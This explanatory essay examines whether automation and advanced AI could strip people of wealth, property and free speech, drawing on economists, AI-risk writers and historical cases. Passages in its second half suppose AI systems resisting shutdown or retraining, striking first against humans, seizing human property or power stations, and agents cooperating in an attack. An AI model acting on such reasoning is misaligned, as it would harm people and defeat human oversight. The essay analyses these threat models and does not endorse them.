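AI has spread faster in military offices. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened an AI service to about three million military and civilian staff. Staff mostly use these systems to write, search and plan. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI reached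 its own agreement with the Pentagon. A supplier could still refuse the government, as an official could in 1973, but the government could look for a replacement.

Replacing civil officials depends less on robots than replacing soldiers or police does. Computers have assessed tax returns and benefit claims for decades, usually by applying fixed rules, while officials handle appeals and unusual cases. In the late 2010s, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme removed officials from some of this work. Staff had previously investigated when a person's benefit claims did not match their tax records. The new system estimated fortnightly income by averaging annual figures, and demanded repayment from people who could not prove the estimate wrong. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before a court case ended it in 2019. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be illegal,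 but the letters went out without an official having to agree to send each one.

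## How people could lose their property while the law still stands

Under Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money that people did not legally owe. People could also lose much of the benefit of owning property even if no one broke the law and land registries, banks and courts all worked as they should. This could happen if other people's wealth grew much faster than theirs, if land and energy became too expensive for them, or if what they owned was no longer useful in the new economy.

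### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose a household's £400,000 of assets grow 5% a year after inflation, while total wealth grows 30% a year because robots are building more robots. No economy has kept up 30% growth for long, so this is only an illustration. After *t* years, the household's share of all wealth is (1.05 ÷ 1.30)^*t* times its starting share.

| Year | Household's assets | Total wealth, as a multiple of the start | Household's share, compared with the start |
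|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | £511,000 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 10 | £652,000 | 14 | 12% |
| 20 | £1,061,000 | 190 | 1.4% |

This is dilution, in which an owner's share of the total shrinks because other people's holdings grow faster. The household in the example is more than two and a half times as rich as before, and nobody has taken anything from it.

A household might earn only 5% a year because it keeps its money in safe bonds or can't buy into the fastest-growing companies. It could also earn 30% like everyone else and spend most of that return. If it spent a quarter of its assets each year, with £100,000 spent in the first year, it would live very well, but its share of total wealth would shrink just as quickly as if it had earned 5%.

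The household could use its extra money to buy more food, clothes and software than before, because goods that machines can make in any quantity should stay cheap. But it would fall behind in bidding for anything scarce that richer people also want. At the start, its assets would pay for four building plots at £100,000 each. If plot prices rose in line with total wealth, each plot would cost £19 million after 20 years, and the household could afford about an eighteenth of one.

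Political influence could become just as expensive. If campaign spending also rose in line with total wealth, someone who once gave £1,000 would have to give £190,000 to contribute the same share of that spending.

### When land and energy become too expensive

Natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time. It would approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

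Land and minerals could become much more expensive for buyers even if natural resources earned only a small share of world income. If world income grew 190-fold and natural resources still earned 5% of it, their owners would receive 190 times as much for the same land and minerals. Most of the increase might go to mines and sites for power stations, but a tenant whose home stood on land that a data centre operator wanted would have to outbid the operator.

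Energy could become expensive in the same way. Suppose a household pays £750 a year for 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, at 25p each. If a data centre could earn £2 from each kilowatt-hour, and new power stations took years to build, the household's bill could approach £6,000. The price should fall again once companies have built enough power stations, unless they run short of sites, fuel or permits.

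Homeowners would gain from rising land prices but might still have to leave. Suppose a woman pays a property tax of 1% a year on a home that rises in value from £300,000 to £6 million. Her annual bill goes from £3,000 to £60,000, which is more than her income, so she has to sell. The sale makes her rich, but she can't buy a similar home nearby. Her neighbour, who rents, also has to leave but gets no money from the rise in prices.

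California's voters dealt with a milder version of this problem in 1978 by passing Proposition 13, which generally limits increases in a home's taxable value to 2% a year until the owner sells. Homeowners facing an AI boom could demand the same protection, as long as their votes still had some effect.

### Houses and debts in an economy without jobs

Other homes might lose most of their value. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is one of the worst assets to own during rapid automation, because it doesn't help make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich wouldn't want to buy it. Land might eventually become valuable, but an ordinary house comes with little of it. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers pay mainly for the building, which wears out, and, in cities, for being near other people. If a city's jobs disappeared,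 fewer people would pay to live there.

This would hurt poorer owners most, since real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Company shares would probably do much better, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

People with mortgages can lose their homes when jobs disappear and house prices fall. Suppose a couple buy a house for £300,000 with a £270,000 mortgage. Local employers automate, both lose their jobs, and the value of the house falls to £200,000. They stop paying, so the lender repossesses and sells the house, and they still owe £70,000. The contract they signed allows the lender to do all of this. About a quarter of Americans already have no wealth or owe more than they own, often because they have borrowed against wages they expect to earn.

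### Why capital might replace labour

Trammell and Patel's essay revisits *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars, heavy taxes or other shocks interrupt it. Rich people save more of their income than poor people do and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third. As owners accumulated machines, each extra machine earned them less, while workers became more productive and their wages rose. The rich could therefore keep accumulating capital without taking an ever larger share of income.

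The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace workers with machines. If wages rise 10% compared with the cost of machines and businesses respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In a standard model of production, with elasticity σ and *k* times as many machines per worker as now,

owners' income ÷ workers' income = (starting ratio) × *k*^((σ − 1)/σ).

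The table starts with owners receiving 40% of income and holds technology fixed.

| Machines per worker, compared with now | Owners' share if σ = 0.5 | Owners' share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 98.5% |

Most estimates put the elasticity below 1. Owners' share did not collapse, as it does in the middle column, because inventions kept giving workers new machines to use. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to raise the elasticity above 1. Robots that could do every job would stay useful no matter how many there were, and their owners would eventually receive nearly all income.

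### Who would own the machines

Wealth is much less evenly spread than income. Economists measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the figure for income would rise to around 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

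Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that, partly because the best investments may not be open to everyone. Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy on a stock exchange, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private. Their value increasingly lies in secret technology, and small savers, unlike large investors, can't pay experts to examine it. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American could not do so through an ordinary workplace pension.

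Small savers can still invest in some private companies indirectly, by buying shares in public companies that own parts of them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. AI might also make it easier to value secretive companies or pool small savings. But if a few people owned nearly all wealth, fewer companies would have reason to sell shares to anyone else.

Losses would also become harder to reverse. A man who gambles away his savings today can rebuild them from his wages. If nobody would pay him to work, he and his children might never recover.

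### Why Trammell and Patel propose a global tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme would be a steeply progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger percentage from bigger fortunes. They want governments to spread both income and the ownership of capital, because owning capital also gives people power.

They want the tax to be global because any investor, including an owner of data centres, can avoid a national tax by building elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes around a decade before she has twice as much capital in the second country as in the first. At 100%, it takes less than a year. Factories that needed no workers could also go almost anywhere. A country that refused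 to join the agreement might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

The economist Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such a tax could hurt workers. Albrecht assumes that savers insist on a certain return after tax. If they want 4%, a 20% tax means that investments have to earn 5% before tax. Businesses drop projects that would earn less, so workers have fewer machines, produce less and earn lower wages. Coordination between countries would not solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. The objection is important while most people still live on wages, but it becomes weaker as wages become a negligible part of income.

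### Whether wages would really disappear

Albrecht also doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. That would require either that people had no advantage over machines in any task, or that capital kept growing without limit. Capital can't easily grow without limit because machines become obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting to spend, new machines have to earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level. Owners might then receive 70% or 80% of income, while workers kept the rest.

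This is a good reason not to assume that labour's share of income must fall to zero, but a household could still lose most of its share of wealth if its assets grew more slowly than other people's. If machines became obsolete quickly, this would be more likely to happen to people who owned older ones.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson gives another reason to expect wages to survive: he thinks people will go on wanting art, conversation and company from other people, however good the machines become. As the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from about 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, people found new work that earlier generations could not have imagined. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* similarly argues that automation changes what is scarce without ending scarcity, and describes cafés that are hiring more baristas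 and reversing some of their automation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. The economist Alex Imas told Patel in a June 2026 interview that he had asked people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but no less for the AI-made one. So people seem to value a connection with an artist, though we can learn little from the experiment about how many artists could make a living.

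In the same interview, Trammell drew a comparison with a Mongolian centuries ago, who might have expected her descendants to have all the horses, yoghurt and tents they could want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. They bought cars, computers and foreign holidays instead, and singers still receive a tiny part of what people spend. Patel added that people who sell services to each other also buy goods from the machines' owners, and that this money doesn't return to human workers unless the owners spend it on human services.

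### Whether a smaller share would matter

Thompson also asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could supply everything people wanted. People without robots could rely on that supply only if the owners shared what the robots made, or a government made them share it, because somebody with no income couldn't buy even cheap goods. Robots also couldn't supply everyone with a house on the same beach.

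In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people without capital would need such transfers to survive, but he cares much less than Patel about inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing even if other people owned galaxies, as long as the political system was stable. He also thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

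The dilution example supports Mowshowitz on the cost. If the household began with average wealth, the average after 20 years would be about £76 million. A yearly tax of 1% on all wealth would then raise £760,000 per household, nearly twice what the household started with. Someone in power would still have to choose to collect the tax. Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality, because great wealth becomes power.

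Mowshowitz and Thompson both doubt that today's property law would survive in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model applies to such an economy, and they do not argue that property rights would last. Mowshowitz lists the survival of property rights among their unstated assumptions, along with humans remaining the main owners of capital and still being able to make sensible decisions about it. If courts stopped protecting owners, a large fortune would be no safer than a small one.

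### What happened to the landowners

Even if courts worked perfectly, people who own capital today might not own the capital of the future. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, comparing humanity to the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. They seemed well placed to profit from industry because it needed huge investments. But within one or two centuries they became minor figures or lost their influence entirely, in many countries without violence.

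Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways offered higher returns than farmland and could grow much faster. A landlord knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a cotton mill could earn, so he couldn't charge the mill's owner as much as the owner would have paid. Many industrialists started with a small loan and one factory, then used their profits to expand, so outsiders had few chances to buy a share.

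British history supports much of this account. From the 1870s, cheap grain from North America pushed down farm rents, and in 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates. Many families eventually sold their land, though nobody had taken it from them. But landowners with coal under their fields or a growing city nearby could do very well. The Grosvenor family's fields outside London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the head of the family, the Duke of Westminster, is still one of the richest people in Britain.

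Unlike those landlords, a modern saver can buy a fund that holds small stakes in thousands of companies. Millidge replies that such funds track established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. He adds that existing owners will find it practically impossible to keep control of a fast-growing economy unless they capture all the new wealth. The smaller the share they capture, the faster they lose control. Suppose each round of growth creates so much new wealth that the old hardly counts. If those who own the wealth before each round capture 99% of the new wealth, the original owners would still have 95% of the total after five rounds, compared with 3% if the figure were half. Millidge thinks the true figure is probably below half, but this is a guess.

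Shareholders might also lose control of companies long before they lost their shares. They already know much less about a business than its managers do, and someone with stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. If those companies were run by AI systems that thought faster and coordinated better than the shareholders, the shareholders might keep the legal right to dismiss those systems but be unable to tell when they should.

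Like Mowshowitz, Millidge expects that most people could still live much better than they do now. He also thinks human political power might outlast human economic power, so governments could keep sharing some of the new wealth. He worries more that independent AI systems would keep part of the value they created, reinvest it and eventually own most of the economy. Human owners would then depend on those systems to respect their property.

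## Whether powerful AI systems would honour human property

Writers disagree about whether AIs would respect human property if no court or police force could make them. Their main dispute is whether AIs could rob people without making their own property less safe.

### The city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that AIs would need property law, since a single AI might control everything, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue all their goals. On the site If Anyone Builds It, they also consider a future with many AIs that do need it. Two of these AIs might agree to leave each other's property alone unless both gain from a trade. Neither would have any reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could offer little resistance.

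An AI might worry that stealing from humans would give it a reputation as a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Human law protects animals only as far as humans care about them, and until fairly recently people often ignored the property rights of other cultures too.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this arrangement would not last because it is too far from the real balance of power. The humans would end up with almost all the power, although nobody could predict when the revolution would happen or what the new government would look like.

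The comparison exaggerates in one respect, because people, unlike mice, can understand a contract and explain what they want. It shows that a statute alone can't keep the weak in charge of the strong, but not that the strong would take everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a more technical argument about trust. People judge a stranger partly by how he has treated others, because they can't read his mind. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, so an AI that saw another rob humans wouldn't have to guess whether it would be the next victim. If inspection proved hard, AIs might redesign themselves to make their intentions easy to check, or build a third AI that both sides trusted. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

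### Assadi's argument, step by step

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He thinks that AIs would have a selfish reason to leave human owners alone, provided that the AIs owned property themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complex economy needs secure property, because people stop working and investing when they expect to lose what they make.
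2. AIs that earned wages and owned assets would have a lot to lose if that economy collapsed.
3. Owners judge their own safety partly by what happens to other owners.
4. If AIs took everything from humans, some AIs would therefore fear that they were next.
5. Those AIs would work and invest less, and even the strongest AIs would find less to buy.
6. As long as this cost more than the seizure was worth, AIs would leave human property alone.

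Assadi supports the first step with the example of War Communism in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The First World War and the civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everyone's property, so their failure is weak evidence about an economy in which only people who do no work have their property taken.

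Assadi illustrates the later steps with Alaska, whose private and state-owned wealth comes to roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything would destroy everyone's trust in property. However, an AI might not imagine being in a human's position as easily as a Texan can imagine being in an Alaskan's.

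Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that humans in this future produce nothing, so AIs could take their property and still promise safety to everyone who works. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will be obsolete one day. He argued that it will then live on its savings, as the humans do, so it won't want a rule that lets those who are useful take property from those who aren't.

Filan then imagined AIs so good that nothing could ever replace them, doing 60% of the work while weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi suggested that robbing the humans could set off something like a general strike by the weaker AIs, or at least make their labour more expensive. Filan replied that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. No human conqueror has had that option. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers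 first, and that small, cheap models might always be best for simple jobs. Assadi's answers are plausible, but they depend on future hardware.

### The conditions Assadi sets

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, because such an AI would have no partners whose trust it could lose. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5–10%, because AI progress has also needed more chips and data, which would be slow to increase.

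AIs also have to join the human economy while they still need people. Assadi expects them to, because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote in January 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He argues that by the time AIs could do everything, they would have built up savings and business relationships under human property law, and changing that law would put those at risk.

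AIs must also be imperfect at cooperating, because if they could act as one, they wouldn't need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi points out that even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal, either because revealing what they know would weaken their position or because they can't bind their future selves. He doubts that inspecting minds would remove these obstacles, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One party might hide a back door in an AI that both had built to enforce a treaty. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but they all came from one developer, so the attack is little evidence of how well AIs with different makers and goals would cooperate.

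Finally, AIs must not come to see humans and AIs as opposing camps. Assadi thinks that denying AIs any rights would encourage exactly that. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained. An AI that wanted to hurt people would not care about the property system, whereas one that wanted only paperclips could peacefully earn money and buy them.

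Assadi told AXRP that the risk of extinction or something comparable would be perhaps 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice that if they didn't, though he was unsure of the figures. He also agreed that his proposal would be pointless if developers could guarantee that AIs would stay loyal forever.

### A game in which both sides want to strike first

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to hold property, but they rely on trade instead of fear. They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to switch off or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own, which gives the AI a reason to resist and to disable anyone who might help the company, including the government.

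Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. Each cell of the table gives the result for AIs first, then for humans.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

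If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

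A law against deleting AIs wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Every such protection requires humans to give something up, so AIs would expect humans to repeal it when it became inconvenient. The two sides also couldn't simply sign a peace treaty, because no court could punish whoever broke it and won the war.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. The contract would stop the buyer from taking the vaccine and withholding the computing time. Property rights would stop anyone from confiscating the computing time later. The right to sue for damage would stop people from threatening to wreck the AI to get better terms. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and each leaves both sides better off.

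In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to stay peaceful if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein think that passing the law would itself help by showing AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

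There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less religious conflict in recent times. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of people who could still benefit from each other.

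The arithmetic also depends on how much the AIs discount later gains, that is, value them less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attack is always better. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for peace to be the better choice. AIs that made thousands of trades a day might easily meet that condition, but AIs that expected their developer to replace them next month might not.

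### When people have little left to sell

An attacker would keep what it had already gained from trade, so it would weigh an attack only against future trade. If AIs expected fewer than 1,667 more trades with a gain of 3 each, an attack would be worth more. If the gain from each trade fell to 0.03, they would have to expect about 167,000 more trades for peace to be worth more. If the gain fell to zero, no number of trades would be enough, and Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then do best by seizing what humans owned.

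Humans and AIs could come into conflict before human work lost all its value. If humans could see that AIs would soon stop needing them, humans would have a reason to attack while they still had a chance. The AIs would know this and might attack first. The peaceful outcome that Salib and Goldstein describe requires that neither side can predict when trade will end.

They argue that trade might last a very long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour can do her own tax return in half an hour, which costs her $500 in lost fees. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI might hire people for work it could do better itself.

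Whether a powerful AI would honour human property would depend on what it was short of. Suppose an AI is short of chips, and steering a robot to repair a server uses chip time it values at £100. A technician will do the repair for food and heating that cost the AI £20, so the AI hires her. If the AI instead has plenty of chips but too little energy, it would prefer the robot, which uses 5 kilowatt-hours a day, because the technician's food, heating and transport use 30. Salib and Goldstein say the AI would then also have a strong incentive to take over the world's power stations and let people starve.

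AIs could have reason to seize human property even while human labour was useful to them, if they could do so with little risk or loss. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. But if AIs were 99% sure to win and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting and humans about 1%. A peaceful division that both preferred would then leave humans with only 1–2% of all resources. If AIs were certain to win without losses and had no use for people, they would have no reason in this model to leave humans anything.

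Assadi's argument is based on what AIs would fear from each other, so it doesn't depend on human labour. This makes it the more relevant of the two arguments under full automation, when people would live entirely on what they owned.

### What stronger groups have done

In the 1820s the Cherokee of the American South-East had treaties with the United States, productive farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. The state of Georgia wanted their land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. The state gave the land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 soldiers began forcing most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

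Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust. Under Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, tribes would take up modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed. Assadi argues that by breaking its treaties, the government made other tribes less willing to negotiate and its later wars more expensive. That is plausible, but his theory depends on such seizures making other owners feel less secure, and white Americans went on buying land and borrowing against it without fearing that Georgia would take their farms next. The state took everything from one group and kept property secure for another, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to do.

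Assadi told AXRP that Jefferson's policy involved something like forced sales, after which a tribe might have kept a tenth of its land. He thinks the policy made economic sense for the United States. If so, a stronger party can have good reason to take most of a weaker party's property, even if it has no reason to take all of it.

Assadi sees Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. British settlers arrived in 1803, and by the mid-1830s violence and disease had reduced several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians to about 200, whom the government moved to Flinders Island. He attributes this partly to the huge technological gap and partly to the lack of any Aboriginal authority to negotiate with. The second explanation is doubtful, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, talked most of the survivors into leaving.

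Many conquerors left people some of their property. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. These cases show that total expropriation is far from inevitable. But these people were useful to their conquerors, since Aztec nobles helped Spain govern and Chinese farmers paid taxes. Humans in a fully automated economy would not be useful to AI systems.

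India's princes are a closer match. They had helped the British rule, but independent India had little need of them after it absorbed their states in the late 1940s. Its constitution promised them yearly payments in return for the power they gave up. The government paid for about twenty years, until Parliament abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in 1971. Many princes kept palaces and other private wealth, which they held under the same laws as other owners. This gives Assadi some support, since the general rules protected them better than a promise made only to them. However, the princes were also citizens with votes and friends in government.

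Portugal's Inquisition shows that robbing a minority can continue even when it hurts everyone else. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who writes that inquisitors seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. This is the loss of confidence that Assadi predicts, yet the Inquisition lasted from 1536 to 1821. It kept the money it seized, while the harm to trade fell on merchants across the country.

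### Whether AIs could rob humans alone

Assadi and his opponents can agree that a society of many AIs would probably want secure property. They disagree about whether AIs could exclude humans without weakening the rules that protect the AIs themselves.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. An AI owns assets worth 100, and its share of everything that humans own would be worth *h*. If AIs take the human property, there is a chance *p* that the habit of seizure will spread and cost this AI everything. It gains on average if

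(1 − *p*) × (100 + *h*) > 100.

| The AI's share of human property | The seizure pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1% |

Yudkowsky and Soares would put *p* close to zero, in which case AIs would gain from seizing human property in every row of the table. Assadi thinks *p* would be high enough to deter them. The table also suggests that people would be safer once they held a very small share of total wealth, because AIs would gain so little by robbing them. People would be in more danger if AIs became strong enough to take their property earlier, while it was still a large share of the total.

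*p* depends on what AIs would learn from watching the seizure. They might conclude that AIs may rob humans, which threatens no AI, or that the useful may rob the useless, which threatens every AI that expects to become obsolete. The seizure would be consistent with either rule. White settlers in Georgia had no doubt that they were safe, because the line was drawn by race, and the line between humans and AIs could be just as clear.

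Assadi's reply compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's software or its corporate structure, but the company doesn't rob him, because the same property law has governed both from the start. The comparison shows that a large gap in ability need not exclude anyone from the law. But courts and police stronger than Amazon also protect the ice-cream seller, and humans would have no such protector unless AIs chose to act as one.

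Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for AIs that may one day be stronger than people. Assadi told AXRP that pigs don't take part in any mutual agreement not to kill, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming. Filan replied that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, although they have certainly considered how future AIs might treat them. So expecting stronger AIs doesn't always produce the caution that Assadi predicts, though AIs might reason more consistently than people do.

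If AIs could reliably read each other's intentions, they would have much less need to draw lessons from what happens to humans. Nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably, although Filan thinks researchers already understand AI systems better than neuroscientists understand brains. If better tools made this possible, developers could also use them to find out what an AI intended towards people before giving it any power.

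Even if robbing humans were a mistake for AIs as a group, one of them might do it. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize some property. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39%. Once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back, because confidence in property rights would already have suffered. Assadi shared the concern about such a chain reaction, but hoped that AIs would police each other to prevent it, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

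## How speech protections could lose their force

In Weingast's game, citizens can stop a ruler from robbing them only if each believes that the others will resist too. They form that belief largely from what they hear each other say, so free speech helps protect property and elections. A ruler who wanted to seize property or end elections would therefore have reason to interfere with speech first, and AI could let him do that without repealing any law.

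### Why people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly misrepresent what they privately want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many dissidents. Plenty of citizens disliked communist rule, but they saw one another waving flags and overestimated its support. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show his strength. Part of the crowd booed him on live television, and he fled the capital the next day.

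Whether a large protest happens can depend on one person, as an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Of ten people who want a new government, the first will protest whatever the others do. The second will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. But if the police frighten the second person into waiting until two others are protesting, the first protests alone, although the other eight are as willing as before. A ruler can therefore prevent a large protest by deterring one person, if he can find out who that person is.

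Research supports the first part of this theory better than the second. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Learning the true number made the men more willing to help their wives look for jobs. But when Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates planned to join a democracy march, those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go. They may have felt that they were no longer needed. Marching in Hong Kong was still fairly safe then, so they also needed the protection of a crowd less than Romanians did in 1989.

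### Finding the second protester

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people, far too few to read everything people wrote. If 50 million adults each write 2,000 words a day, they produce 100 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so a state would need more than 800,000 people to read everything. At 20 US cents per million words, roughly what developers charge for their smallest models, AI could read it all for $20,000 a day.

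The state would still need access to the messages, and good encryption can prevent that unless the police get into people's phones. The software would also make mistakes. In a country of 50 million adults, if one in 10,000 is organising a protest and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about half a million innocent people and at most 5,000 organisers. A democratic police force could hardly use such a list. A dictator might not mind the errors, because people would write more carefully if they knew a careless joke could put them on the list.

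The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Police tended to buy more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

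Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so Beraja and colleagues couldn't measure its effect simply by comparing areas that had more and less of it. They used the weather instead. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also breaks out locally. Weather that favoured protest had less effect in areas whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in those purchases, a fairly large difference between areas, reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was at least half. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

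The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis, and only at the weaker 10% level in the other two. Police departments also chose how much of the technology to buy, so areas with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The data cover unrest rather than speech and end before chatbots became common. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

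The study found that repression can help pay for better technology. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers and assigned more of their new hires to desk jobs, which leaves fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order.

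### Chatbots that refuse political requests

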